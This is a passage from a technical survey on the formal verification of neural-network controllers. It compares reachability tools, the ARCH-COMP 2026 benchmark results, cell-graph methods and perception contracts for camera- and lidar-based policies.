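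Linear bounds, as in alpha-beta-CROWN, enclose the network's output between two linear functions of its input. Many tools combine a description of the network with one of the dynamics. Because a physical system keeps moving between actions, these tools also have to enclose the states it passes through during that time.

### Why errors can explode

A loose bound at one step gives the next step a larger set to start from. The network's output usually varies more over a larger set, so the next bound is looser still. Suppose the true dynamics shrink every set to 80% of its width w, and the approximation adds half the square of w:

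w' = 0.8w + 0.5w².

When a straight line approximates a smooth curve, the error typically grows with the square of the width. At w = 0.4, the shrinking and the added error cancel out, so the computed width grows if the start set is wider than this and shrinks if it is narrower. From a start set of width 0.5, the computed width reaches 0.75 after five steps, 4.4 after ten and 13 after eleven, by which point the true width has fallen to 0.04. From a start set of width 0.25, the computed width falls to 0.07 after ten steps.

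Tian and colleagues give an example with two state variables, where ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³, ẋ₂ = u, and both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9. They used POLAR, a tool that encloses the network in a Taylor model. The remainder interval for the network grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. The remainder for the dynamics grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the error came from the network. A thousand simulated runs stayed within much smaller boxes than POLAR computed. BBReach avoids the error from the network because it uses the exact action in each cell.

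A higher-degree Taylor polynomial is not always more accurate. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π. On the slightly wider range from −4 to 4, Xie and Alanwar measured errors of up to 0.82 for a Taylor polynomial of degree 4 and up to 700 for one of degree 32. They propose Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole range instead of a single point and reduce these errors to 0.031 and less than a billionth.

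They then tested both kinds of polynomial on Tora, the cart on a spring, with its usual start box and with larger ones. The two results agreed to eight digits on the usual box. With a start box 82 times as wide, they differed by at most 10% after five steps. By the ninth step, the Taylor set was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev set, and at the tenth it reached a width of 196 and the tool stopped. The Chebyshev set stayed at most 16 wide, about eight times the true width.

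Even with perfect polynomials, a tool that encloses a tilted set in a box at every step would introduce error, because the corners of each box add states that the next step must also propagate. This is known as the wrapping effect. In some of Xie and Alanwar's tests with high-degree polynomials, the true sets shrank to a point while both methods' computed sets grew rapidly, which they attribute to the boxes.

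### Splitting the start set

The usual remedy is to split the start set and analyse each piece separately. In the example with w' = 0.8w + 0.5w², the width grows without bound from a start set of width 0.5, but halving the set is enough to get a proof. But as with cells, halving every side gives 2ⁿ pieces in n dimensions, and each must be analysed over the whole horizon.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the tool CROWN-Reach divided the start set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes to prove that a drone reaches and holds its target height. For a robot that steers around an obstacle, it used 640 boxes. These divisions were uniform, with a separate setting for each problem. A tool can also split the start set only when an analysis fails. Xie and Alanwar did this by halving the widest side, and their Taylor method then needed only two to four pieces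 on the start sets they tested.

Splitting resembles refinement in CEGAR because both add detail when a result is inconclusive. For a network on its own, *Out of the Shadows* (2025) comes especially close to the full CEGAR loop. Its program first encloses all outputs for a set of inputs. If the enclosure touches the unsafe set, the program looks for a real counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the input set, uses output bounds to narrow the pieces, and tries again.

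In a closed loop, CEGAR splits the cell where a spurious path fails. If a reachable set becomes too large at step 30, a tool that splits the start set has to begin again at step 0 with every piece. Runs from different pieces may also pass through the same region, which the tool then analyses several times. A graph contains each cell only once, whichever runs reach it and at whatever time, so it can also prove safety for unlimited time. However, a graph search continues from whole cells, while reachability tools can keep the exact shape of a set and the links between variables from one step to the next.

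Some reachability methods choose more carefully where to add detail. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) argues that splitting the start set scales poorly with the number of state variables, and uses the safety constraints to guide refinement instead. This is closer to CEGAR, since the property determines where to refine. *TTT* (2024) chooses at which time steps to use a slower but tighter calculation. For the same error, it computed reachable sets 20% to 70% faster than earlier hand-tuned methods.

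### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Four tools entered its category for neural controllers in 2026, and the organisers ran them all on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the dynamics, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth, immrax, treats the bounds as the state of a larger system, so simulating that system once gives bounds for all runs.

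None of the four refines a graph of cells using counterexamples. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes five entrants, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV and GoTube, and none of them does so either. Unusually, GoTube bounds the runs at each time directly from the start set, so errors do not accumulate from step to step, but its guarantee is statistical.

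The 12 benchmarks from 2026 have between 2 and 12 state variables. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Every property covers a fixed time, usually 10 to 50 control steps. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the properties.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
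| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Tora, tanh output | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
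| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

Some benchmarks have several variants. CORA reported results for all 23 variants, with 14 proofs, 7 violations and 2 unknowns. CROWN-Reach reported 14 proofs, 7 violations and 1 unknown, and JuliaReach reported 11 proofs, 4 violations and 2 unknowns. The verdicts barely changed from 2025, but JuliaReach became much faster on several problems.

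The results for immrax are hard to compare because it assumes the network updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It proved four of the six variants with reported results, including cruise control in 0.12 seconds. It found a violation for a pendulum that the other three tools proved safe. Both results can be correct because the assumption changes the system. Its result for attitude control is unclear because the results table lists a violation but the text describes a proof.

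The quadrotor proof is limited evidence that reachability tools can verify systems with twelve state variables, because only six of the variables vary at the start and the other six begin at exactly zero. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the starting range of each varying quantity to 1% of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The other benchmark with twelve variables, an airplane, is unsafe. All three tools that reported a result found a violation, which requires only one unsafe run.

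Cart-pole has only four state variables but 500 control steps, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes errors accumulate. CORA proved the property for start ranges reduced to 40% of their original width, or about 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown", and the other two tools have no reported result.

No tool in the competition solved spacecraft docking for the full start set. The speed limit depends on the distance to the docking point, which makes it the competition's only non-linear safety condition. CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably, although the simulated runs looked stable. ReachECO succeeded on a similar docking task, but its policies had one action per cell, and ReachECO could repair them.

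How a network is trained can matter more than which tool checks it. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but the designers trained one on sets of states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds on the one trained on sets.

The benchmark closest to the policies that Vinzent and colleagues verify is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system in which nine networks choose among nine climb and descent advisories. The system must stay safe for any acceleration the pilot chooses within the limits of an advisory. The rules also allow tools to fix one choice per step, either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest together, and all three tools that entered did so. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe with the middle value but found a violation with the other, so the system fails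 the original requirement there. A graph of cells could cover all the pilot's choices by including edges for each acceleration.

The start sets are also small in several benchmarks. In Tora, each variable starts in a range 0.02 or 0.03 wide, and in attitude control the ranges are 0.01 wide. ReachECO's cruise-control proof covers nearly all approaching cars within 100 metres that can still avoid a crash. A tool that does well on small start sets may have to split a region that large into a very large number of pieces.

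### Trainify against Verisig 2.0

Jin and colleagues compared Trainify with Verisig 2.0, which uses Taylor models and accepts only networks with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and property on its own policies. Verisig 2.0 verified 8 of 16 on ordinary networks of the same size, returned "unknown" for 2 and could not handle the other 6.

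| Task and network | Property | Trainify, per round | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 × 16 | reaches the top | 26.8 s | 45.5 s |
| Mountain car, 2 × 200 | reaches the top | 29.1 s | 3,709 s |
| B1, 2 × 20 | reaches the target | 89.0 s | 4.6 s |
| B1, 2 × 100 | reaches the target | 66 s | 28.2 s |
| B1, 2 × 100 | stays in the safe region | 3.8 s | 28.2 s |
| B2, 2 × 100 | reaches the target | 1.3 s | unknown after 55.3 s |
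| Tora, 3 × 100 | stays in the safe region | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
| Tora, 3 × 200 | stays in the safe region | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |

Network size had the clearest effect. On mountain car, going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer made Verisig 2.0 about 80 times slower but hardly affected Trainify. But on the smaller B1 network, Verisig 2.0 was 19 times faster than Trainify at proving that the policy reaches its target.

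The count of 16 against 8 is not evidence that Verisig 2.0's bounds were too loose. Both "unknown" results concern ordinary B2 policies that miss the target in some simulated runs, so no correct tool could have proved the property. The six unsupported cases include a pendulum and a cart-pole network with ReLU neurons. The others concern properties that Verisig 2.0 cannot express, such as a minimum speed whenever the car is near a certain position. A cell graph has an advantage here because a model checker can test many kinds of property on it.

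The times are not comparable either. Trainify's times cover one round of its loop, while Verisig 2.0's cover a single check of each network. Verisig 2.0 also computes guaranteed enclosures, which takes more computation than running Trainify's numerical optimiser. Neither tool checked the other's networks.

### BBReach against three reachability tools

Tian and colleagues also tried Verisig 2.0, POLAR and ReachNN* on the 28 cases where BBReach succeeded. ReachNN* samples a network's outputs and fits a polynomial to them. The times below are for one processor core, except those for ReachNN*, which used 32.

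| Task and network (tanh) | BBReach | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, 2 × 20 | 46 s | 45 s | 17 s | not proved |
| Tora, 3 × 20 | 133 s | 69 s | 45 s | 1,610 s |
| Tora, 4 × 100 | 112 s | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| B5, 4 × 200 | 8 s | 1,443 s | 157 s | not proved |
| Cruise control, 4 × 100 | 15 s | 2,617 s | 677 s | not proved |
| **Proved, all 28 networks** | **28** | **11** | **24** | **13** |

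Verisig 2.0 does not support ReLU, which half of the 28 networks use. It verified 11 of the other 14. On the larger Tora network, Verisig 2.0's bound on the action had reached 10 million when it stopped. POLAR and BBReach both verified 24 networks, and POLAR was faster on 7 of them, mostly small ones.

Tian and colleagues report that BBReach was up to 182 times faster than POLAR, but in that comparison BBReach ran on 20 cores and POLAR on one. With one core each, BBReach was 21 times faster on the network with the 182-fold speedup, and up to 45 times faster on the cruise-control network in the table.

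As with Trainify, the tools checked different networks. BBReach checked policies with an abstraction layer, and the other tools checked ordinary networks of the same shape. Tian and colleagues tried to be fair to the other tools by training the ordinary networks from small starting weights. With larger starting weights, Verisig 2.0's sets became much too large on every task except one. The results for the reachability tools therefore depend on a choice that designers may not make in practice.

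These comparisons are also old. *POLAR* and Verisig 2.0 both date from 2021, and *POLAR-Express* (2023) describes a later version of POLAR that can use several cores. The later version took much less time than Verisig 2.0 on every benchmark that both could handle. In the tests with more state variables, Verisig 2.0 either had much larger errors or covered fewer steps.

Tora allows a rough comparison with current tools, because Tian and colleagues used the same start and goal sets as the 2026 competition. For networks with three layers of 20 neurons, BBReach took 133 seconds on one core and 8.6 seconds on 20 cores. In the competition, JuliaReach took 0.1 seconds, CORA 2 to 5, and CROWN-Reach 6 to 7. The hardware and networks differ, and BBReach also had to show that the policy avoids an unsafe region, but it probably no longer has a speed advantage on small networks. The competition has no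 Tora network with four layers of 100 neurons, the size at which BBReach was the only one of the four tools to succeed.

### What "unknown" means and how costs grow

A reachability tool can return "unknown" for an unsafe policy or for a safe one whose computed sets are too large, so Xie and Alanwar say the verdict carries no information. In one of their tests, the Taylor method's proof failed at step 17 of 100 because the computed set grew explosively, while the Chebyshev method proved the same system safe. Tools reduce these verdicts by searching for violations separately. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs and, if one violates the property, confirms the violation with guaranteed bounds.

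For the integer systems that Vinzent and colleagues study, CEGAR always ends with an answer if it has enough time and memory, so an unfinished run means only that the program reached one of those limits. Reachability tools and CEGAR with continuous states do not have this guarantee in general.

| Method | More state variables | Larger network | Longer horizon | Kinds of property | Meaning of "unknown" |
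|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell graph with solver queries (Vinzent and colleagues) | The number of cells can grow exponentially | Each query can take exponentially longer | No extra cost, since a proof covers unlimited time | Safety, or a limit on the probability of failure | Time or memory ran out |
| Cell graph with one action per cell (Trainify) | The number of cells can grow exponentially | Almost no effect | No extra cost for properties over unlimited time | Safety, reaching a goal and other temporal properties | The policy may be unsafe or the cells too coarse |
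| Set propagation with one action per cell (BBReach) | The number of boxes can grow exponentially, but merging limits it | Almost no effect | Each step adds time and some error | Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states | The policy may be unsafe, or the bounds or merged boxes too loose |
| Set propagation from one start set | Descriptions of sets get longer and errors often grow | Each step takes longer and errors often grow | Each step adds time, and errors can explode | Safety and reaching a goal, usually within a fixed time | The policy may be unsafe or the computed sets too large |
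| Set propagation with a split start set | Halving every side gives 2ⁿ pieces per round | Every piece takes longer | Every piece needs the full number of steps | Safety and reaching a goal, usually within a fixed time | Some pieces remain undecided, and more splitting may settle them |

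## Policies that act on camera or lidar input

Most of the policies discussed so far read the state directly, as a short list of positions, speeds or counters. A policy that steers by camera, or by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, reads hundreds or thousands of numbers instead. Its closed loop has an extra part, the sensor. If s(x, e) is the image that the sensor produces in state x under conditions e, such as the lighting, the next state is

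x' = g(x, π(s(x, e))).

### Input size and the missing sensor model

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera on its wing. A program first reduces each picture to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. Even then, dividing the brightness of each pixel into two intervals would give 2^128 cells, or about 3 × 10^38. Almost all of these cells would contain only pictures that look nothing like a runway.

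The verifier can divide the state space instead of the pixel space. The state has only two variables, the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, so dividing each into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells. The number of pixels affects the size of the network but not the number of cells.

The missing sensor model is the harder problem. To find the edges out of a cell, the program needs every image the camera might produce from the states in that cell, and nobody has a formula for that set of images. Many verification methods instead start from one image and let each pixel vary slightly. Katz and colleagues point out that this leaves out changes such as different lighting or skid marks on the runway.

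The same shortcut exists for lidar. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that has an obstacle straight ahead, so its policy must not choose "forward" for any reading in a small box around the expected one. This box lets every beam vary independently, so it can include readings that no arrangement of walls would produce.

### Lidar in a known room

A verification program can model lidar if it is given the positions of the walls. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) uses such a model to verify a robot that moves among obstacles with straight edges.

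Suppose the robot is at (a, b), and one beam, at a fixed angle φ, hits a wall along the line x = 10. The beam hits the wall 10 − a to the right of the robot and (10 − a) tan φ above it, and these two numbers are the network's inputs for that beam. Since φ is fixed, both are linear functions of the robot's position. The formula changes only when the beam passes a corner and hits another wall.

Sun and colleagues divide the room into regions, with boundaries at the positions where a lidar beam hits a corner. Within each region, every beam keeps hitting the same wall, so the lidar reading is a linear function of position plus a constant. If the dynamics are linear and the network uses ReLUs, the only cases left to distinguish are which neurons are active.

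They write that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of beams and corners. In a two-dimensional room the growth is slower, because m straight lines divide a plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. Eight beams, ten corners and ten walls give at most 90 lines and 4,096 regions, but 360 beams in the same room could give about 6.5 million regions.

To reduce the work, the program first forms larger regions from a few of the beams. If the policy cannot step from a region into one of these larger regions, the program removes the edges to all the small regions inside it at once. It then marks every region that touches an obstacle as unsafe. Next, it marks every region with an edge to an unsafe region as unsafe too, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Start states in the remaining regions are safe for all time.

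The proof assumes an exact map, beams without noise, and a lidar that always faces the same way. If the robot could turn, the beam angles would depend on the state and the formula would no longer be linear. *Case Study* (2019) addresses a less restricted problem, an autonomous racing car with a bicycle model for its motion and a formula for its lidar readings. It tests how existing verification tools perform as the number of beams and the network size grow.

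### A second network that draws the image

Katz and colleagues replace the missing formula for camera images with another neural network. They collected 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, each with a known position and heading, and trained a generative adversarial network on them. One part of this network, the generator, produces images, while a second part learns to distinguish them from the originals. The generator takes as input the aircraft's state and two numbers between −1 and 1, which account for differences between pictures taken from the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

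The generator's output is the controller's input, so connecting them gives one network with four inputs instead of 128. Tools for policies that take the state as input can then verify this network. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the two extra numbers. The graph therefore also covers runs in which the runway's appearance changes at every step.

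Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator, which produces better images, and then a smaller ReLU network to replace it, because most verifiers handle only simple ReLU networks. When they trained the small network adversarially, it showed signs of mode collapse, producing too few kinds of image. A proof based on it would have left out many plausible images. Training the small network to copy the larger one's images worked better.

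"Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models" proves that a controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway and guides it to a small area near the centre, provided that the camera produces only images that a generator network can draw from the aircraft's state. To test this condition, the paper uses a verifier to find, for each training picture, the closest image that the generator can draw from the same state. The two rarely match exactly, and the controller may steer differently on each.

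A verifier could cover part of this gap by letting each pixel of the generated image vary by the largest distance found. This would add 128 inputs to every query without adding cells. However, the looser bounds could cause false alarms, and the proof would still cover only images that resemble the training set.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) describe how the image changes with the state using geometric transformations that a program can bound, instead of learning the image model. They obtain guaranteed over-approximations of the reachable sets. The method works only to the extent that such transformations describe what the camera records.

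### Why faster control is harder to verify

The taxiing controller in Katz and colleagues' proof chooses a new steering angle once per second. Steering more often usually improves control but makes the proof harder. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured the share of the 16,384 cells from which they could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

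| How often the controller acts | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| Once per second | 90% |
| 2 times per second | 89% |
| 10 times per second | 76% |
| 100 times per second | 0% |
| Continuously, with the new method | 84% |
| Continuously, with 10% wider error margins | 83% |

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If the grid covers the same 22 metres across the runway as the training pictures, each cell is about 0.17 metres wide. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways by 0.87 metres per second, or less than a centimetre per step at 100 steps per second. From most positions in a cell, the aircraft is still in that cell after one step, but from positions close to the boundary it crosses into the next cell, so the graph contains an edge from the first cell to the second. The abstract aircraft can take such an edge at every step and drift 17 metres in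 one second.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues solve this by making the time step of the graph independent of the control frequency. In each cell, they replace the joined generator and controller with a linear function of p and θ plus an error range. They then assume the aircraft steers continuously according to this model and compute where it can be at the end of the time step. The program rounds to whole cells only once per time step, no matter how often the real controller acts.

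The weak point is the error range, which is estimated by comparing the linear function with the network's outputs. Two verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum, were used to check whether the network always stays within this range. Neither could decide for about 80% of the cells, even though alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 12 hours. Most of the decided cells passed, but a few had a violation about 5% beyond the range. Widening the range by 10% barely changed the verified area, but the verifiers still left most of the cells undecided. The figures of 84% and 83% therefore assume an error range that remains unproved for most of the state space.

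According to ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, Cai and Bak reduced the over-approximation differently, by composition and unrolling. Composition treats several parts of the loop as one function, which preserves the link between the state and the action. Unrolling puts several steps into one query, so the program rounds to cells less often. As in bounded model checking, each additional step makes the query larger.

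### Bounding the error of the estimate

Many camera-based controllers first estimate the state from the image and then act on the estimate. A verifier can ignore the image and assume that the estimate lies within a certain distance of the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this approach to the taxiing aircraft.

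Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards in time on a grid of states. For each state, it computes how close a run from that state comes to the unsafe set when the estimation errors are always as harmful as possible. The state is safe if that distance is positive. The taxiing controller multiplies the two estimates by constants and adds the results, so the most harmful error in each estimate is always at one end of its range. The program can therefore compute the worst case without approximating the controller.

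Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline, they proved safety for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. Each computation took at most two seconds. At 99.7%, the proof failed for the original controller but succeeded for some controllers with different constants.

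This percentage is not the probability of a safe run. If errors were independent and the network processed ten pictures per second, about 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. One such error may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover runs that contain one.

The second case study is a rover that drives in the dark, where its position error grows by 10 centimetres per second until it turns on its headlights. One of its controllers is a neural network, so Lin and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the network's output over all possible estimates. They then computed, for each state, how long the rover could safely drive without light.

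In a simplified version of this task, the reachability tool NNV reported an unsafe region with 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of the one found by the paper's method. Random simulation, by contrast, missed many unsafe states in the main rover study, even with 10,000 runs from each grid state.

The grid's size limits how far this approach can scale. With 100 points along each of four dimensions (the rover's three state variables and time), the grid already has 100 million points.

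### Contracts that depend on the state

A fixed bound on perception error has to cover the states where perception is worst. A perception contract lets the bound depend on the true state, so it can be tight where perception is accurate and loose elsewhere. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, 2021) derive such a bound from the safety requirement. They compute how much error the controller can tolerate in each cell, then measure how often the perception network stays within that limit.

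Suppose a car is at distance y from the centre of its lane and estimates this distance as ŷ. The controller moves the car by −0.5ŷ, so its new distance is y' = y − 0.5ŷ. The car must never get farther from the centre, which means |y'| ≤ |y|. If y is positive, this holds exactly when ŷ is between 0 and 4y. At y = 1, the estimate may be up to 1 too low or 3 too high. If the contract allows the same error in both directions, the limit is 1.

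Each cell has a single error limit that must work for every state in it, so the limit for the cell from 0.3 to 0.6 is 0.3. Halving the cell keeps the limit at 0.3 for the first half and raises it to 0.45 for the second. Finer cells make the abstraction smaller in CEGAR, but in this method they let the contract allow larger errors without losing the safety proof, so it covers more of the network's actual behavior.

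The full method also corrects for bias by fitting a linear function to the network's estimates in each cell and centring the contract on that function instead of the true value. An optimiser then finds the nearest estimate that would violate the requirement, and the contract stops just short of it. Finally, the program checker CBMC verifies the controller's code with the contract in place of the camera and network.

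Hsieh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512 × 256 pixel images. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and must stay within 2 metres of the centre. The researchers divided position and heading into 40, 80 and then 160 cells. The tests covered three types of road at two times of day.

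With 160 cells, the contract contained more than 90% of the network's estimates in several cells but almost none in others, including those around the lane centre. This is because, as in the one-variable example, any error at y = 0 moves the car away from the centre, so the contract cannot allow any.

Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem because a car in these states is well positioned. But the safety argument has to cover every step, including those that begin near the centre. A different requirement near the centre could help. In the example, if a car within 0.3 of the centre only has to stay within 0.3, an error of 0.3 is allowed throughout that region.

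They also tested a robot that uses a different perception network to drive between rows of crops, and found the same pattern. In both cases they proved safety for all estimates that the contract allows, but only measured how often the network's estimates satisfy the contract on test images. They warn against reading this frequency as the probability that the whole system is safe, because the test images may not occur in the same proportions on a real road.

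### Refining a contract

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, come closest to CEGAR. They start from a range of conditions, such as brightness and the angle of the sun, and search for a part of it in which the system is safe:

1. Run the real perception code on sampled states and conditions. Fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Compute the states that the system can reach from the start set if the estimates can take any value that the contract allows.
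3. If all these states meet the safety requirement, this start set is finished.
4. If at some time none of them does, report a counterexample.
5. If only some of them do, halve the start set, remove conditions in which the estimates are poor, fit a new contract and continue from step 2.

The method has been applied to an aircraft that lands by camera and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. The landing system uses a neural network to find known points on the runway, then calculates the aircraft's position from them. The drone compares its camera images with a model of the room.

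| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | brightness, angle of the sun | brightness, fog |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled estimates inside the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates inside it during simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs under the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs under the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

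The remaining conditions for the landing system form an irregular region. The program removed most settings with very weak or very strong ambient light, and some with normal ambient light where sun glare hid the runway markings. At the same sun angles but with dimmer ambient light, the system worked because the sun made up for the missing brightness.

For a larger set of start positions, the program reported a counterexample after splitting the start states five times and narrowing the conditions eight times. All 30 simulated runs from the reported region violated the requirement.

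Two of the refinement steps differ from those of CEGAR. The first removes conditions. CEGAR's refinement removes only behaviour that the real system doesn't have, so the final proof still establishes the original property. A landing under strong glare can really happen, so removing it weakens the property. The result is still useful, because the operator learns when not to rely on the camera. An alternative closer to CEGAR would divide the conditions into parts, keep every part and fit a separate contract to each. This could allow a proof that the aircraft lands safely in both bright and dim light, even if a single contract for both would be too loose.

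The second difference is that the program refines after every partial violation, much as Trainify does, without testing whether the violation is real. When it fits a new contract, it also doesn't recheck start sets that have already passed. The proof for those sets carries over if each new contract lies inside the old one. Li, Yang and colleagues observed this nesting in a test on the landing system, but regression does not guarantee it.

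### What the percentages guarantee

Step 2 proves safety only for runs in which every estimate satisfies the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates violated it, an average of 14 per landing, so the proof probably applies to few of these runs, if any. In one run, the aircraft left the computed reachable set, although it still landed safely. The evidence that runs with contract violations are safe comes from the simulations, and 30 safe landings out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

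Li, Yang and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for the share of estimates that satisfy the contract. If a share p̂ of n independent samples lies inside a fixed contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For the landing system, n = 40,000 and δ = 0.001, so the correction is 0.9 percentage points and the true share is at least 91.4%. But the formula requires samples that weren't used to choose the contract, and the program fits the contract to these same samples. With so many samples, reusing them may matter little, and testing the finished contract on new ones would remove the problem.

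A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring the share closer to 100%. To cover almost every run of 1,000 estimates, the contract would have to miss far fewer than one in 1,000. Current results are far from that, since the drone's contract is designed to contain only 70% of the estimates. A contract that missed so few would have to allow larger errors, and the safety proof might then fail. An alternative is to prove that the system can tolerate a limited number of violations.

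The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Li, Yang and colleagues list changes in this distribution after deployment as a main limitation of their method.

### Could the full refinement loop work on images?

The methods above split different things and leave different links unproved.

| Method | What the program divides | What it proves | What remains assumed or only sampled |
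|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar formula (Sun and colleagues) | The room | Safety for all time | The map is exact and the beams have no noise |
| Image generator (Katz and colleagues) | The state space | Safety for all generated images | The generator can draw what the camera sees |
| Linear model with an error range (ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues) | The state space | Safety for the linear model | In most cells, the model contains the network's behaviour |
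| Bounded estimation error (Lin and colleagues) | State space and time | Safety for all errors within the bound | Errors stay within the bound |
| Safety-based contract (Hsieh and colleagues) | Position and heading | Safety for all estimates within the contract | Estimates stay within the contract |
| Refined contract (Li, Yang and colleagues) | The start set, while removing conditions | Safety for all estimates within the contract | Estimates stay within the contract |

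Running Vinzent and colleagues' full refinement loop on images would require suitable predicates, a test for spurious counterexamples and a sensor model that includes the real sensor's behavior.

Predicates on single pixels would not work. Two runway images usually differ in almost every pixel, so one round of witness splitting could add over a hundred predicates, more than the method can usually handle in total. The program would also have to carry each predicate back to the previous step. The condition "pixel 37 will be brighter than 0.6", written in terms of the earlier state, contains the whole image generator, so later queries would contain the generator too.

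Predicates on the state avoid both problems. For the taxiing aircraft, they would be bounds on p and θ, as for any other policy. But if the graph allows any lighting at every step, it contains false paths that require glare in one picture and darkness in the next. To remove them, the program could treat the lighting as a state variable that stays constant during a run and add predicates for it. The footbridge abstraction treated the robot's load the same way.

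Bounds on single variables can fit the policy's decisions poorly. The taxiing controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, so with accurate estimates the steering changes direction at the slanted line 0.74p + 0.44θ = 0. Boxes can approximate this line only in small steps.

Work on robot planning shows how a program might find slanted cuts by itself. Pan, Liu and Mao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, use a refinement loop modelled on CEGAR to divide a planning problem into parts that are easy to solve. A neural network scores each possible decision, and the planner searches for the best score in small improvements. A region is a counterexample if the planner can get stuck in it far from the best decision. The program then finds the easiest route between two places where the planner might get stuck, and cuts the region across that route.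 Each cut is a threshold on a weighted sum of variables, the same form as a linear predicate.

These cuts make planning faster, but they don't prove safety. Pan and colleagues can check exactly that the resulting parts are easy to solve when the dynamics are piecewise linear, but neural networks are too large for an exact test, so they check those only on samples. A safety verifier could still use such cuts as predicates, since a bad choice would slow the refinement loop but could not make its proof wrong.

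**Spurious counterexamples.** The test from the earlier sections needs one more step when the model includes a lidar formula or an image generator. For each state of the run, the program uses the formula or generator to compute the lidar reading or image, then evaluates the network on it. This is fast in both cases and shows whether the path is real in the model.

A path that is real in the model may still depend on an image that no camera would produce. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) encounter this problem with image classifiers in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, where they use a generator to represent changes such as fog. They note that a counterexample may reveal a fault in either the classifier or the generator, and that someone has to examine it to find out which. If the generator is at fault, more training data may help.

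A simulator could automate part of this. Suppose the abstract path requires the aircraft to steer away from the centreline at p = 2. The program can place the aircraft there in the simulator, vary the lighting and run the real controller. If the controller ever steers away, that step is possible in the simulator. Otherwise, the step can't be ruled out, because some untried lighting might cause it. Ruling it out would require covering every image the camera can produce from that state, which requires the missing sensor model.

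The same problem arises with bounds on the estimation error. Lin and colleagues' method can supply the sequence of errors that leads to a crash, but not the images that cause them. A long series of extreme errors in the same direction would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but is plausible if they share a cause, such as glare throughout a landing.

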